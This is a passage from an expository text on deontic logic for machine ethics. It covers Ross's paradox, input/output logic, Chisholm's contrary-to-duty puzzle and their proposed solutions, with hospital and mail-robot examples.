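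A lawgiver can still close the gaps with a general rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Lawyers know a version of it as *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". Von Wright insisted that this rule is a further norm with an unusually wide content, not a definition of permission. A designer who defines P as ¬O¬, and then lets the robot do whatever is P, adds this norm to every code, even those whose lawgivers left it out. Many logic programs go further by default negation, treating an act as not forbidden whenever they cannot prove that it is forbidden.

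The opposite rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, sounds more cautious but can be impossible to obey. The hospital's code permits the robot neither to play music nor to refrain from playing it, so this rule would forbid both. Von Wright suggested a weaker version that forbids only *doing* what no rule permits, so that refraining is always allowed. This version would keep the robot from playing music, but it would also stop the robot from calling for help when a patient falls, if nobody had thought to permit that. Logic can rule out the unrestricted ban, but choosing the better closing rule for a hospital is an ethical question.

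Even when the hospital gives the robot a strong permission to use the lift, it may only be announcing that it will tolerate this. Von Wright said that the holder of a permission has a *right* if others must not prevent the act, and a *claim* if others must make it possible. Rule 3 does not specify whether porters may block the lift or whether anyone must hold the door. Without further rules, a formula P(p) expresses toleration at most.

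### Jørgensen's dilemma

Logicians usually call an argument valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. Orders are neither true nor false, so by this definition an order cannot be the conclusion of a valid argument. Yet "Deliver every dose that is due; the dose for bed four is due; so deliver the dose for bed four" looks as good as any argument about facts. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen posed this problem in the late 1930s. Either such arguments are invalid, or validity must be something other than preserving truth. One response is to reason instead about norm-propositions, which are statements about norms. These are true or false, so ordinary logic applies to them. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay, Herzig and colleagues, 2013) describes this as the mainstream response. The other response is to build a separate logic of imperatives.

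### Input/output logic

Most formal work ignored the dilemma. Makinson and van der Torre (2003) point out in *What is Input/Output Logic?* that the possible-worlds semantics of the 1960s made matters worse by assigning truth values to norms. Makinson returned to the problem in 1999, and he and van der Torre published input/output logic in 2000. It treats a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires when a holds. The pair is not a formula, so it has no truth value and can't be negated or joined to another norm with "or".

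Let d be "a dose is due", q "it is quiet hours" and r "the robot records the delivery". Rules 1 and 2 become the pairs (d, m) and (q, ¬m). Suppose the hospital also requires a record of every delivery, which adds the pair (m, r). Call the set of these three pairs G. Rule 3 is a permission, so it needs separate treatment.

The simplest output operation is

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))),

where A is the set of known facts and Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in ordinary logic. The computation has three steps. For A = {d}, a dose due outside quiet hours, it goes like this:

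1. Work out what follows from the facts. The result includes d but not q or m.
2. Collect the requirements of all norms whose conditions are in that set. Only (d, m) applies, so the result is m.
3. Add whatever follows from those requirements, such as "m or s", where s is "the robot plays music".

The fact that a dose is due (d) is not in the output, because a dose being due does not make it obligatory that one be due. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic here to a "secretarial assistant" that prepares the information that goes into the code and unpacks what comes out, but does not create norms.

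Rules of derivation describe the same process. They lead from pairs to further pairs:

| Rule | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the input (SI) | (a, x) | (b, x), if b implies a |
| Conjoining outputs (AND) | (a, x) and (a, y) | (a, x ∧ y) |
| Weakening the output (WO) | (a, x) | (a, y), if x implies y |
| Disjoining inputs (OR) | (a, x) and (b, x) | (a ∨ b, x) |
| Cumulative transitivity (CT) | (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) | (a, y) |

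The simplest operation obeys SI, AND and WO. The others are optional. OR is useful when the robot has incomplete information. Suppose the robot must call a nurse when a patient is in pain and also when a patient has a fever, and it knows only that a patient has one or the other. The obligation to call a nurse then follows only if the logic includes OR.

CT allows the robot to use an output as a new input. With it, the robot can derive a duty to record from the fact that a dose is due:

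1. (d, m) is in the code.
2. (m, r) is in the code.
3. (d ∧ m, r) follows from line 2 by SI.
4. (d, r) follows from lines 1 and 3 by CT.

Without CT, the robot doesn't have to record a delivery until m is a fact, which is factual detachment. CT adds a form of deontic detachment, so the robot might record a delivery too early. In input/output logic, the designer makes this choice once for the whole code, rather than each time they translate an English "if", as in SDL.

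During quiet hours, when A = {d, q}, the output still contains both m and ¬m, and therefore every other statement. Makinson and van der Torre's remedy is to keep as many norms as possible without letting the output contradict itself or the facts. Here that means dropping either (d, m) or (q, ¬m), and each choice gives its own output. The robot can accept whatever appears in at least one of the two outputs, which gives it both m and ¬m but nothing about music, as in the table. Or it can accept only what the two outputs share, which gives it no instruction about the delivery.

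Makinson and van der Torre admit that the results depend on how a code is worded, and they ask whether this is a virtue or a vice. Suppose rule 1 requires the robot to deliver the dose and tell the nurse. If this is a single norm, a robot that accepts only what the outputs share loses the duty to tell the nurse along with the duty to deliver. If the drafter splits it into two norms, the robot keeps the duty to tell the nurse, even though most hospital managers would think the two versions mean the same thing.

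Permissions such as rule 3 are in a second list of pairs. An act is positively permitted if it follows from the obligations plus at most one permission from that list, treated as if it were an obligation. Without this limit, permission to use the lift and permission to use the stairs would together imply permission to do both at once.

Another notion of permission is meant for people who write rules. It protects an act from prohibition if forbidding the act would conflict with a permission already given. In an example from Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Deontic Logic in Computer Science*, someone must do homework and may watch television if they do it. A ban on television on Sundays would conflict with this permission because it would also cover Sundays on which the homework is done. A hospital could check for such conflicts before adding a rule.

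### What each reading costs a machine

If statements about obligation only report what a code requires, the knowledge base contains only facts. "The code requires the delivery" is then the same kind of fact as "the lift is on the second floor", and a robot can store either without acting on it. Adding a rule that the robot must obey the code doesn't help, because it only adds another fact about what the code requires. The designer has to build compliance into the software that chooses actions. Bringsjord and colleagues did this by assuming that the robots fulfil their stringent obligations. Broersen and colleagues describe an architecture in which obligations compete with an agent's desires and intentions. A "benevolent" agent gives priority to norms and an "egocentric" one does not, although both could have the same reports about the code.

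One can reply that this separation is an advantage. A robot may need information about the hospital's code, the law and the manufacturer's instructions, which will sometimes conflict. If the formulas are reports, the robot can store all three without contradiction, and people can decide which of them it should follow. I see no problem here that good engineering couldn't solve, but the proof now covers less, because it shows only what the code requires. A separate proof is needed to show that the robot will comply.

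If O(m) is read as a report of a norm, something has to make the report true. For a hospital's rules, that can be the written rulebook. For what morality requires, it has to be something other than a document, and cognitivists think such a thing exists. Von Wright left the truth of moral principles out of his book, and he doubted that they are prescriptions unless God issued them.

If O(m) is an order, the robot does not have to infer that it should comply, because the order already requires it to. But orders are neither true nor false, so a proof from orders cannot preserve truth and needs some other guarantee.

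In input/output logic, a derivation of (d, r) shows that the code yields r when given d. Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, call this semantics "operational rather than truth-functional", because the meaning of an obligation is given by a procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Programs can carry out this procedure. Steen (2020) gives methods, with a proof-of-concept implementation, for deciding whether a set of norms makes something obligatory in a given situation. But "the code yields r" is itself a report that can be true or false, so the question of compliance arises again.

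Another reply starts from von Wright's comparison of orders with promises. Saying "I promise" makes it true that one has promised, and perhaps entering O(m) in the knowledge base likewise makes it true that the robot ought to deliver. This is plausible for house rules, but if it held for morality, a designer could not enter a false duty. J, the code that obliges a robot to end a patient's life support, would be correct once it was entered.

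In *Deontic Logic: Categorical Norms*, a later chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright calls a set of commands consistent if, in any situation, it is logically possible to obey all those that apply. He then asks why inconsistent commands should be impossible rather than merely unwise. If one person orders a window opened and another forbids it, both commands exist, and there is a conflict of wills. If one person gives a child both commands and punishes the child for either choice, observers would call this irrational or even mad. Von Wright considers the problem more serious than any technicality of deontic logic, because norms have no logic if no two of them can contradict each other.

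On this view, axiom D describes a single rational authority, which few hospitals have. The pharmacy may have written rule 1 and the night manager rule 2, so D is not guaranteed to hold for a robot that takes orders from both, even on the reading most favorable to the axiom.

A valid argument could also be defined by obedience instead of truth, so that an order follows from others if nobody can obey them without obeying it too. The argument about bed four is then valid, and so is the step from "deliver the medicine" to "deliver the medicine or destroy it".

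## Deriving new obligations from old ones: Ross's paradox

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross attacked this kind of step in 1941. Walter Dubislav and Jørgensen had proposed reasoning with orders by describing the state of affairs in which somebody has obeyed the order, drawing a conclusion from that description in the usual way, and turning the conclusion back into an order. Ross applied the method to "Post the letter!" and got "Post the letter or burn it!" Anyone who burns the letter obeys the second order. Hansen points out in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that any other act could take the place of burning. The method therefore derives infinitely many orders from a single one, and a person obeys some of them however badly they behave.

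### Line by line

The same thing happens in SDL. Let *mail* stand for "the robot mails the letter" and *burn* for "the robot burns the letter", with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and".

1. O(mail) is the premise.
2. mail → (mail ∨ burn) is a theorem of propositional logic.
3. O(mail) → O(mail ∨ burn) follows from line 2 by the inheritance rule.
4. O(mail ∨ burn) follows from lines 1 and 3 by modus ponens.

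Only line 3 uses a principle about obligation, so anyone who accepts the premise but denies the conclusion has to reject the inheritance rule. The conclusion also follows from the semantics, even if there is no ideal world in which the robot burns the letter.

Giving up necessitation alone doesn't block the derivation. Von Wright's first system lacks necessitation, but it lets us replace a sentence after O with a logically equivalent one and split a duty to do two things into two duties. "Mail" is equivalent to "(mail ∨ burn) ∧ mail", so O(mail) gives O((mail ∨ burn) ∧ mail), and splitting this duty gives O(mail ∨ burn). Von Wright first called the result "odd" and later "not in the least paradoxical".

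The puzzle arises even without the example of burning the letter. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) instead uses a version with two independent duties, to post the letter and to water the plants. The inheritance rule then yields a duty to post the letter or *not* water the plants. This happens because if one set of situations counts as required, every larger set that contains it does too.

### The Samaritan and the guard

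Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle, from 1958, removes an "and" rather than adding an "or" as Ross's case does. Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this means O(help ∧ robbery), the inheritance rule gives O(robbery), because "help ∧ robbery" implies "robbery". Jones's duty to help a robbery victim then implies that the robbery ought to happen. By the same rule, if robbery is forbidden, so is anything that implies a robbery, including helping somebody after one.

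Åqvist's 1967 puzzle uses knowledge instead of help. A bank is being robbed, and Jones, the guard, ought to know about it. K(r) means "Jones knows that r", where r is "a robbery is under way". Nobody can know what is false, so K(r) implies r, and O(K(r)) therefore implies O(r). But the bank ought not to be robbed, so O(¬r) also holds, and axiom D rules out having both O(r) and O(¬r). James Forrester's "gentle murder" paradox derives a duty to murder from a duty to murder gently in the same way.

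One repair keeps the rule and changes the translation. *On the Sick Father, the Repentant Sinner, and Other Problems* (Hilpinen, 2019) discusses medieval forerunners of these puzzles and argues that they rest on confusing two readings of a sentence, one in which "ought" governs the whole sentence and one in which it governs only a part. On the second reading, the robbery is a fact and the duty covers only the help: robbery ∧ O(help). *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics* (Li) builds a logic on the same idea. It treats knowledge as true belief and places only the belief under the "ought", while the truth of what Jones believes depends on the actual world. Jones can then have a duty to know about the robbery without a robbery being obligatory.

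This is a good answer to Prior and Åqvist, but it doesn't resolve Ross's paradox, because his example contains no background fact to move outside O. It also depends on the translator formalizing each sentence correctly. "The robot ought to help the patient who has fallen" has to become fall ∧ O(help), and if the translator writes O(help ∧ fall) instead, a theorem prover can't detect the mistake from the formula alone.

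### A planner and a checker

Whether O(mail ∨ burn) does any harm depends on how the machine uses it. Suppose a prover gives a mail robot two obligations, O(mail) and O(mail ∨ burn). A planner treats each obligation as a goal and scores a point for each goal it reaches. A checker accepts an action only if it satisfies every obligation.

| Action | Satisfies "mail"? | Satisfies "mail ∨ burn"? | Planner's points | Checker's verdict |
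|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the letter | yes | yes | 2 | accept |
| Burn the letter | no | yes | 1 | reject |
| Do nothing | no | no | 0 | reject |

While the postbox is open, the planner mails the letter. If somebody has sealed the postbox, burning scores highest, and the robot destroys a letter that it could have mailed the next day. A planner that handles its goals one at a time can fail even when the postbox is open. If it starts with the disjunction, "mail the letter or burn it", and lighting a match takes less effort than a trip to the postbox, it burns the letter and can then no longer mail it.

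The scores are also arbitrary, because they depend on which consequences the prover happens to derive. The inheritance rule also yields O(mail ∨ ¬burn), which the planner satisfies by doing nothing but violates by burning the letter. If the prover adds this third obligation, burning and doing nothing tie at one point each, and the planner no longer prefers burning.

The checker does not have this problem, because its verdicts are the same with or without the derived obligations. If an action makes p true and p implies q, the action also makes q true, so a derived obligation never rules out an action that satisfies the original. An action that violates the original is still ruled out, because the original stays on the list. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses a filter of this general kind as a "shield" for a program that plays Pac-Man,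 and its encoding of Ross's case never derives a duty to burn the letter.

The argument depends on the original obligation staying on the list. If the mail robot delegates the job and passes on only O(mail ∨ burn), the second robot's checker will accept burning the letter.

Choosing a planner's goals more carefully can make it safe. Klein and Marra (2020), in *From Oughts to Goals*, start from the principle that a rational agent who believes she ought to do something makes it a goal in her plan. They apply this only to *basic* oughts, the ones an agent starts her deliberation with, and only where these do not conflict. A *derived* ought is a necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, condition for fulfilling a basic one. The mail robot would then have one goal, to mail the letter. "Mail or burn" would be a condition that any successful plan meets, but burning the letter would not achieve the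 goal.

Derived oughts are still useful. In an example Klein and Marra take from Horty, someone ought to repay Ann ten euros and can do so only by staying away from the cinema, so they ought to stay away. Staying away is only a means of repaying Ann, but a planner that ignored the conclusion might go to the cinema and spend the money there.

The designer still has to decide which oughts are basic, and the wording of the code can mislead. Ota Weinberger's example is a duty to keep the window closed and play the piano. Splitting it gives a duty to play the piano, although playing with the window open may be forbidden. A hospital's code might similarly say "lock the wheels of the bed and lift the patient". If a designer enters this as two basic duties and the wheels won't lock, a planner that tries to fulfil as many duties as possible will lift the patient from a bed that can roll away.

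### True but misleading

Many defenders of the inheritance rule accept O(mail ∨ burn) and say it sounds strange only because of what listeners expect in conversation. Listeners expect speakers to give the relevant information they have. If someone knows that you ought to mail the letter but says only that you ought to mail it or burn it, their statement is true, but it leads you to think, wrongly, that either would do.

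Von Fintel (2012), in *The best we can (expect to) get?*, defends this view, which goes back at least to R. M. Hare in 1967. A speaker can add "but the choice is up to him" to "John ought to wear a tie or a scarf" without sounding repetitive, which suggests that the choice was not part of the original meaning. Another piece of evidence is that the impression of choice disappears under negation. "Nobody has to wear a tie or a scarf" implies that nobody has to wear a tie, as the inheritance rule predicts. Von Fintel also notes that sentences such as "You don't have to bring alcohol, but you do have to bring wine" sound absurd, though they ought to make sense if the rule is wrong.

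Cariani (2013), in *‘Ought’ and Resolution Semantics*, objects that defenders need a different explanation for each puzzle. Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, is the best person to review a book but will probably never write the review if he accepts. It seems true that he ought to accept and write, and false that he ought to accept. Conversational rules about "or" can't explain this, because the example has no "or". Von Fintel argues that the context shifts, because people who deny that he ought to accept are ignoring the possibility that he will write the review.

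Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Inheritance*, reply with the case of a professor who will probably write the review if he accepts, but whose failure to write it would close several universities. Accepting still seems wrong, and this judgment can't come from ignoring an unlikely success, because he is likely to succeed. Yet they find it absurd to say that he has to accept and write but doesn't have to accept, and they quote Cariani's later admission that critics of the rule have said little about such sentences. Their proposal keeps the rule only when certain background assumptions hold.

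The conversational reply keeps every inference, which makes it attractive for a theorem prover. But it depends on a speaker who chooses what to say, and a prover may list O(mail ∨ burn) whether or not it is helpful. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted software to explain its proofs in plain English. An overseer who reads "the robot ought to mail the letter or burn it" will think the robot may do either, so such software should report the strongest obligation it has.

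### "Or" as a choice

Others make the choice part of the meaning. "You may have the gin or the whiskey" seems to permit the gin and to permit the whiskey, an effect that philosophers call free choice permission. SDL does not support this inference, and adding it as an axiom, P(p ∨ q) → (P(p) ∧ P(q)), has disastrous results, as McNamara shows in *Deontic Logic*, a handbook chapter adapted from an encyclopedia entry:

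1. Suppose that P(p).
2. Then P(p ∨ q), by the inheritance rule applied to permission.
3. Then P(q), by the new axiom.

If free choice is added as an axiom, then everything is permitted if anything is. It also follows that nothing can be obligatory, because O(p) implies P(p) by axiom D, P(p) now implies P(¬p), and P(¬p) means that p is not obligatory. A logician who wants free choice as an axiom must therefore weaken another part of the logic.

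One way to block Ross's inference is to count "you ought to do A or B" as true only if each option occurs in at least one of the best worlds, since no best world contains a burnt letter. But a case by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, discussed in *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* (Fusco 2015), suggests that this condition is too weak. Ralph ought to repay a loan, and he may go to the cinema. It still sounds wrong to say that he ought to repay the loan or go to the cinema, although both are permitted. Fusco's explanation is that "you ought to do A or B" implies "if you don't do A, you ought to do B". This holds for a sick host who ought to cancel a party or postpone it, but Ralph does not acquire a duty to see a film by failing to repay his loan.

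Building free choice into "ought" creates its own problem by invalidating an inference that von Fintel relied on. Suppose John has to wear a tie and may not wear a scarf. On the best-worlds version, "John has to wear a tie or a scarf" is false, so "John doesn't have to wear a tie or a scarf" is true, even though he has to wear a tie.

For a written code, a simpler solution is to state permissions separately. If a hospital wants its robot to use the lift or the stairs as it prefers, the translator can write O(lift ∨ stairs) ∧ P(lift) ∧ P(stairs). In SDL, the first formula alone doesn't guarantee that both options are permitted, since it is true even if the robot uses the stairs in every ideal world. When permissions are written separately, O(mail ∨ burn) need not be read as permission to burn the letter.

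### Weakening the rule

The remaining option is to reject line 3 of the derivation. Neighbourhood semantics does this by giving each world a list of required propositions, where a proposition is a set of worlds. O(p) is true at a world if the set of worlds where p holds is on that world's list. The list may contain "mail" without containing "mail ∨ burn", so the inheritance rule fails. Logicians call the result a non-normal logic.

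Dropping the rule also blocks useful inferences. A duty to deliver the medicine and record the delivery no longer implies a duty to deliver it. Deontic detachment can fail too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ought to visit Tom and ought to give him a letter if they visit him. Even if a logic combines these into a duty to visit Tom and give him the letter, the duty to give him the letter does not follow.

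Sven Danielsson tried to keep the good cases by allowing a duty to do A and B to yield a duty to do A only if A and B are suitably independent. This blocks the route from "(mail ∨ burn) ∧ mail", because mailing the letter without mailing or burning it is impossible. But Hansen found a way round the restriction with the help of a second duty, to write the letter:

1. O(mail) and O(write) combine into O(mail ∧ write).
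2. This is equivalent to O((mail ∨ burn) ∧ ((mail ∨ ¬burn) ∧ write)).
3. The robot can write the letter without mailing or burning it, and it can also do none of the three. The two halves of line 2 therefore count as independent.
4. So O(mail ∨ burn) follows.

The restricted rule still blocks inferences that people want. Hansen notes that one can't conclude from a ban on stealing that stealing is forbidden to readers of Proust. Likewise, a robot banned from entering an isolation ward could not prove that it must not enter with a trolley.

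Cariani's replacement starts from a list of options, ranks them and sets a threshold for what is permissible. "You ought to do A" is true if all the best options are ways of doing A and no listed way of doing A falls below the threshold. Burning the letter falls below it, so "mail or burn" is not obligatory. But the same rule seems to imply that people have no duty to feed their pets, since giving them poisoned food is an impermissible way to do so. Cariani answers that poisoned food isn't normally among the relevant options. That works for conversation, but a planner may list every option it can find. Once poisoned food is on the list, the duty to feed the pets disappears, and only the more specific duty to give them safe food remains.

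Hyperintensional logics go further by not always allowing logically equivalent sentences to replace each other after O. In Kit Fine's version, the content of a command depends on which actions exactly comply with it. Mailing complies with "mail", while both mailing and burning comply with "mail or burn", so the second command does not follow from the first. This creates a problem for software, because many provers begin by rewriting formulas into an equivalent standard form, which in such a logic could change the obligations they express.

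*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) denies that there is a paradox. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and argues that nobody may add an "or" to a program without some basis in fact. But Ross's "or" needs no such basis, since "mail or burn" follows from "mail" by logic alone. The program avoids the paradox because it lacks the inheritance rule. Without that rule, the programmer must write separate rules for any derived duties the robot needs.

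### What the rule assumes

Under the inheritance rule, obligation attaches to states of affairs and passes to whatever they entail, whether the entailed state is the point of the duty, a side effect or a misfortune that gave rise to it. Someone who thinks that duties concern acts done for reasons will not see why a robbery should inherit the moral status of the help that follows it.

Hansen describes a reading on which the commitment is harmless. If O(p) means only that p is necessary for meeting all the demands of some authority, the rule is correct by definition. A robot that must mail the letter to meet every demand must also, trivially, mail it or burn it. This reading suits a checker, and it is close to what Klein and Marra mean by a derived ought. But O then means less than "ought" does in most ethical codes, which are supposed to guide people's actions. The reading also doesn't help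 once the robot can no longer meet every demand. When the postbox is sealed, "mail or burn" and "mail or don't burn" are both still necessary for full compliance, and the robot can't work out from either formula whether to keep the letter.

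## Duties that arise when a duty is broken: Chisholm's puzzle

A mailroom robot should have a rule for when the postbox is sealed, such as "if you do not mail the letter today, tell the sender". This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when another obligation has not been met. Rules about apologies, late fees and incident reports all have this form. Robots need such rules because a bed left in a corridor or a fault in another machine can stop them from meeting their obligations. The lack of these rules was the first problem that Bringsjord and colleagues could not solve.

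Database designers already had the same problem. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum separate hard constraints, such as that nobody's age ever decreases, from soft ones, such as that borrowers return library books within three weeks. A library cannot control its borrowers, so its software must be able to record that a book is late and then apply another rule, such as a two-dollar fine. Broersen and colleagues make a similar point about groups of autonomous programs, which may decide to break a norm.

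Meyer and colleagues list twelve well-known puzzles of deontic logic, including Ross's paradox. They consider all of them harmless for this kind of work except those about contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Four sentences about Jones

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known of these puzzles in 1963. It has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
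3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The story is consistent, and none of the sentences follows from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features. Let g be "Jones goes" and t "Jones tells them he is coming". The translation closest to the English leads to a contradiction in SDL:

1. O(g) is the first sentence.
2. O(g → t) is the second.
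3. ¬g → O(¬t) is the third.
4. ¬g is the fourth.
5. O(t) follows from lines 1 and 2 by axiom K.
6. O(¬t) follows from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
7. ¬O(¬t) follows from line 5 by axiom D, and contradicts line 6.

The second and third sentences are both conditionals. In each, O can apply to either the whole conditional or only its "then" part, which gives four combinations, and all of them fail.

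| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | contradiction |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → O(t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | both sentences are redundant |

The problem in the second row comes from the inheritance rule. Whenever Jones goes, "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" is true, so O(g) implies O(¬g → ¬t). For the same reason, O(g) also implies O(¬g → t), so a formula of this kind gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home. The problem in the third row is that a conditional with → is true whenever its "if" part is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now accepts that SDL cannot express the third sentence.

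Giving up axiom D removes the contradiction but leaves Jones with a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to. In any logic that keeps K and necessitation, two such duties make everything obligatory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out. Treating the puzzle as a dilemma is also a mistake, because Jones can do everything right by going and telling them. McNamara and Prakken knew of nobody who had tried to solve the puzzle by allowing duties to conflict.

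Many proposed solutions have a smaller problem, the "pragmatic oddity". They allow O(g) and O(¬t) to be combined into O(g ∧ ¬t), a duty to go without telling anyone. In a version about a broken promise, the result is a duty to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

### Two ways to detach a duty

The two kinds of detachment do not depend on how a logic translates "if". With O(q|p) for "given p, q is obligatory", they are:

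- Factual detachment: from O(q|p) and p, infer O(q).
- Deontic detachment: from O(q|p) and O(p), infer O(q).

Factual and deontic detachment are both attractive. It would be hard to see the point of a conditional duty that never led to a plain one, whatever the facts. And if Jones must go, and must tell his neighbours if he goes, planning to stay at home does not seem to excuse him from either duty. But in Chisholm's story, deontic detachment gives O(t) and factual detachment gives O(¬t). Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that adding both rules to SDL makes it inconsistent. Changing the meaning of "if" does not help as long as both rules apply without restriction.

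Some logicians keep only factual detachment. They replace → with a conditional that means roughly "if p were the case, q would be", so that a false "if" part no longer makes the whole sentence true. Forrester's gentle murder puzzle of 1984 shows a moral drawback of this choice. In the puzzle, Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently, and he is going to kill her.

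1. O(¬kill) is the first premise.
2. kill → O(kill gently) is the second.
3. kill is the third.
4. O(kill gently) follows from lines 2 and 3 by factual detachment.
5. O(kill) follows from line 4 by the inheritance rule, since killing gently is killing.
6. Lines 1 and 5 contradict axiom D.

Line 4 is hard to accept even without the last two lines. Smith can still decide not to kill anyone, yet because he will kill, he already has a duty to do it gently. A designer who adopts unlimited factual detachment therefore assumes that people who will do wrong can have a duty to do it in a better way, even while they can still avoid doing it.

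Some logicians reject the inheritance rule instead. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, object that anyone who is told not to kill must be able to infer that strangling is forbidden. Others apply "ought" only to the gentleness and not to the killing, much as in the repair of the Good Samaritan puzzle. That may resolve the Smith example, but it doesn't help with Chisholm's third sentence, which has no adverb to separate from the rest.

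### Duties that change with time

Loewer and Belzer base their solution on the observation that duties begin and end. For example, they had a duty to finish their paper by 1 August 1981, until the editor extended the deadline. In their version of Chisholm's story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and she ought to call ahead if she buys it. Once it is settled that she will not visit, she ought not to call.

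Logicians picture time as a tree of possible histories. The histories still open at any moment share a past and differ in their futures, and people ought to do whatever they do in the best of them. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. On Monday, the best open histories are ones where you help her and don't apologise on Saturday. If Friday passes without your help, those histories are closed, and in the best of the rest you apologise. So you have a duty on Monday not to apologise on Saturday, and a duty after Friday to apologise, but you never have both duties at once. Deontic detachment works as long as you can still keep the promise, and factual detachment works only once it is settled that you have broken it.

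This suits a robot that must deliver a dose by noon and report any delay afterwards. It does not suit Chisholm's own example, as McNamara and Prakken note, because Jones would tell his neighbours *before* going. While he still has time to go, his absence is not settled, even if he has decided not to go. Under this logic, he therefore has a duty to announce a visit that he is not going to make. A hospital robot could have the same problem when a person is about to break a duty. If it is clear at half past eleven that a porter who must collect a patient at noon will not come, the robot should arrange a replacement then, but the logic would not require this until noon, when the porter's absence is settled.

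Prakken and Sergot found another gap in the logic. Suppose someone ought to attend a neighbour's birthday party and, later, to pay their taxes. Once they miss the party, none of the histories that used to be best is still possible. Surely they still ought to pay their taxes, but this follows only if the new best histories resemble the old ones as closely as possible, and the logic does not guarantee that.

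The most serious objection comes from examples in which time plays no part. Prakken and Sergot imagine these rules for a holiday cottage:

1. No cottage may have a dog.
2. A cottage without a dog must not have a warning sign.
3. A cottage with a dog must have a warning sign.

Suppose the rules say that there must be no dog, that there must be no warning sign if there is no dog, and that there must be a sign if there is a dog, but there is a dog. All the rules apply at the same moment, so the logic cannot assign the conflicting duties to different times. If present facts count as settled, the dog creates a duty to have a sign, while the first two rules still imply a duty not to have one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that this case is inconsistent in a temporal logic that handles the example of a broken promise well. If present facts do not count as settled, as in a system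 that J. van Eck published in 1982, the contradiction disappears, but so does the duty to put up a sign.

One could rewrite the rules so that the dog must leave by tomorrow and the sign must stay up until then. That may be enough for a robot caretaker, which can only change the future, but not for an inspector who needs to know whether the cottage is breaking a rule now. Meyer and colleagues give a version of the example for machines, in which there should be no error, there should be a warning if there is an error, and there should be no warning if there is none. A monitoring program, like the inspector, needs to detect whether a rule is being broken now.

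### Ideal and actual duties

Another family of solutions needs no reference to time and uses two operators, one for what ought ideally to happen and one for what ought actually to happen. Deontic detachment yields ideal duties and factual detachment yields actual ones. The cottage ideally ought to have no sign but actually ought to have one. Axiom D allows this because it applies to each operator separately.

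José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed the most elaborate version, which Singh used as the basis for a Kantian test. In their system, a conditional duty becomes an actual duty when its condition is fixed, and what people have decided to do counts as fixed. If you decide to break your promise, you have an actual duty to apologise, while keeping the promise is only an ideal duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, because you could still change your mind.

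The objection is serious for a robot because a planner that dropped a delivery from its schedule would also remove the actual duty to deliver, and a checker that looked only at actual duties would approve the new schedule. A designer could avoid this by treating the porter's decisions as fixed but never the robot's own. Even then, the label "ideal" would be too weak for some duties, such as Smith's duty not to kill his mother, which remains an actual duty whatever he has decided.

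### Conditional obligation as a primitive

In 1956, von Wright proposed treating O(q|p) as a basic operator instead of defining it in terms of O and "if". Chisholm's sentences then become O(g), O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g, which are consistent and independent. The usual semantics ranks possible worlds, and O(q|p) is true when q holds in the best worlds where p holds.

This semantics supports deontic but not factual detachment. Jones therefore has an unconditional duty to tell his neighbours that he is coming and never an unconditional duty not to, even when he stays at home. Loewer and Belzer consider this a failure because once Arabella is not going, she has an *actual* duty not to call, which the logic cannot express. Many defenders of the approach add a restricted rule that allows factual detachment when the condition p is settled, but this brings back the question of when something is settled.

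Prakken and Sergot think it is correct to leave out ordinary factual detachment. On their account, the duty to kill gently applies only in the context where Smith kills. It can guide him there, but choosing to kill does not cancel his duty not to kill, so if he kills gently he obeys one duty and still breaks the other. A robot could use such duties by looking up what the code requires in its present situation, while keeping the original duty on its list.

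They complain that the logic misses some real conflicts. Suppose the cottage's rules forbid dogs, forbid signs, and require a sign if there is a dog, and the authorities have declared that the rules have no exceptions. On a natural reading, these rules conflict as soon as a dog is possible, because the ban on signs has nothing to do with dogs and should still hold when there is one. In the logic, they are consistent, because the best worlds have neither a dog nor a sign, and the best worlds with a dog have a sign. A designer who used a theorem prover to look for contradictions in a hospital's code would miss this kind of conflict.

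Prakken and Sergot wanted a principle that keeps unrelated duties in force in the context of a violation. Their first attempt, in 1996, allowed unwanted inferences, and they found the right restriction hard to state.

### The white fence

The remaining family treats rules as defeasible, which means that they hold unless something overrides them. "Birds fly" is a typical defeasible rule, because it gives way when the bird is a penguin. Perhaps the duty to have no dog gives way in the same manner when there is a dog. Prakken and Sergot's best-known example shows what is wrong with this idea. It is another set of cottage rules, from their 1996 paper:

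1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

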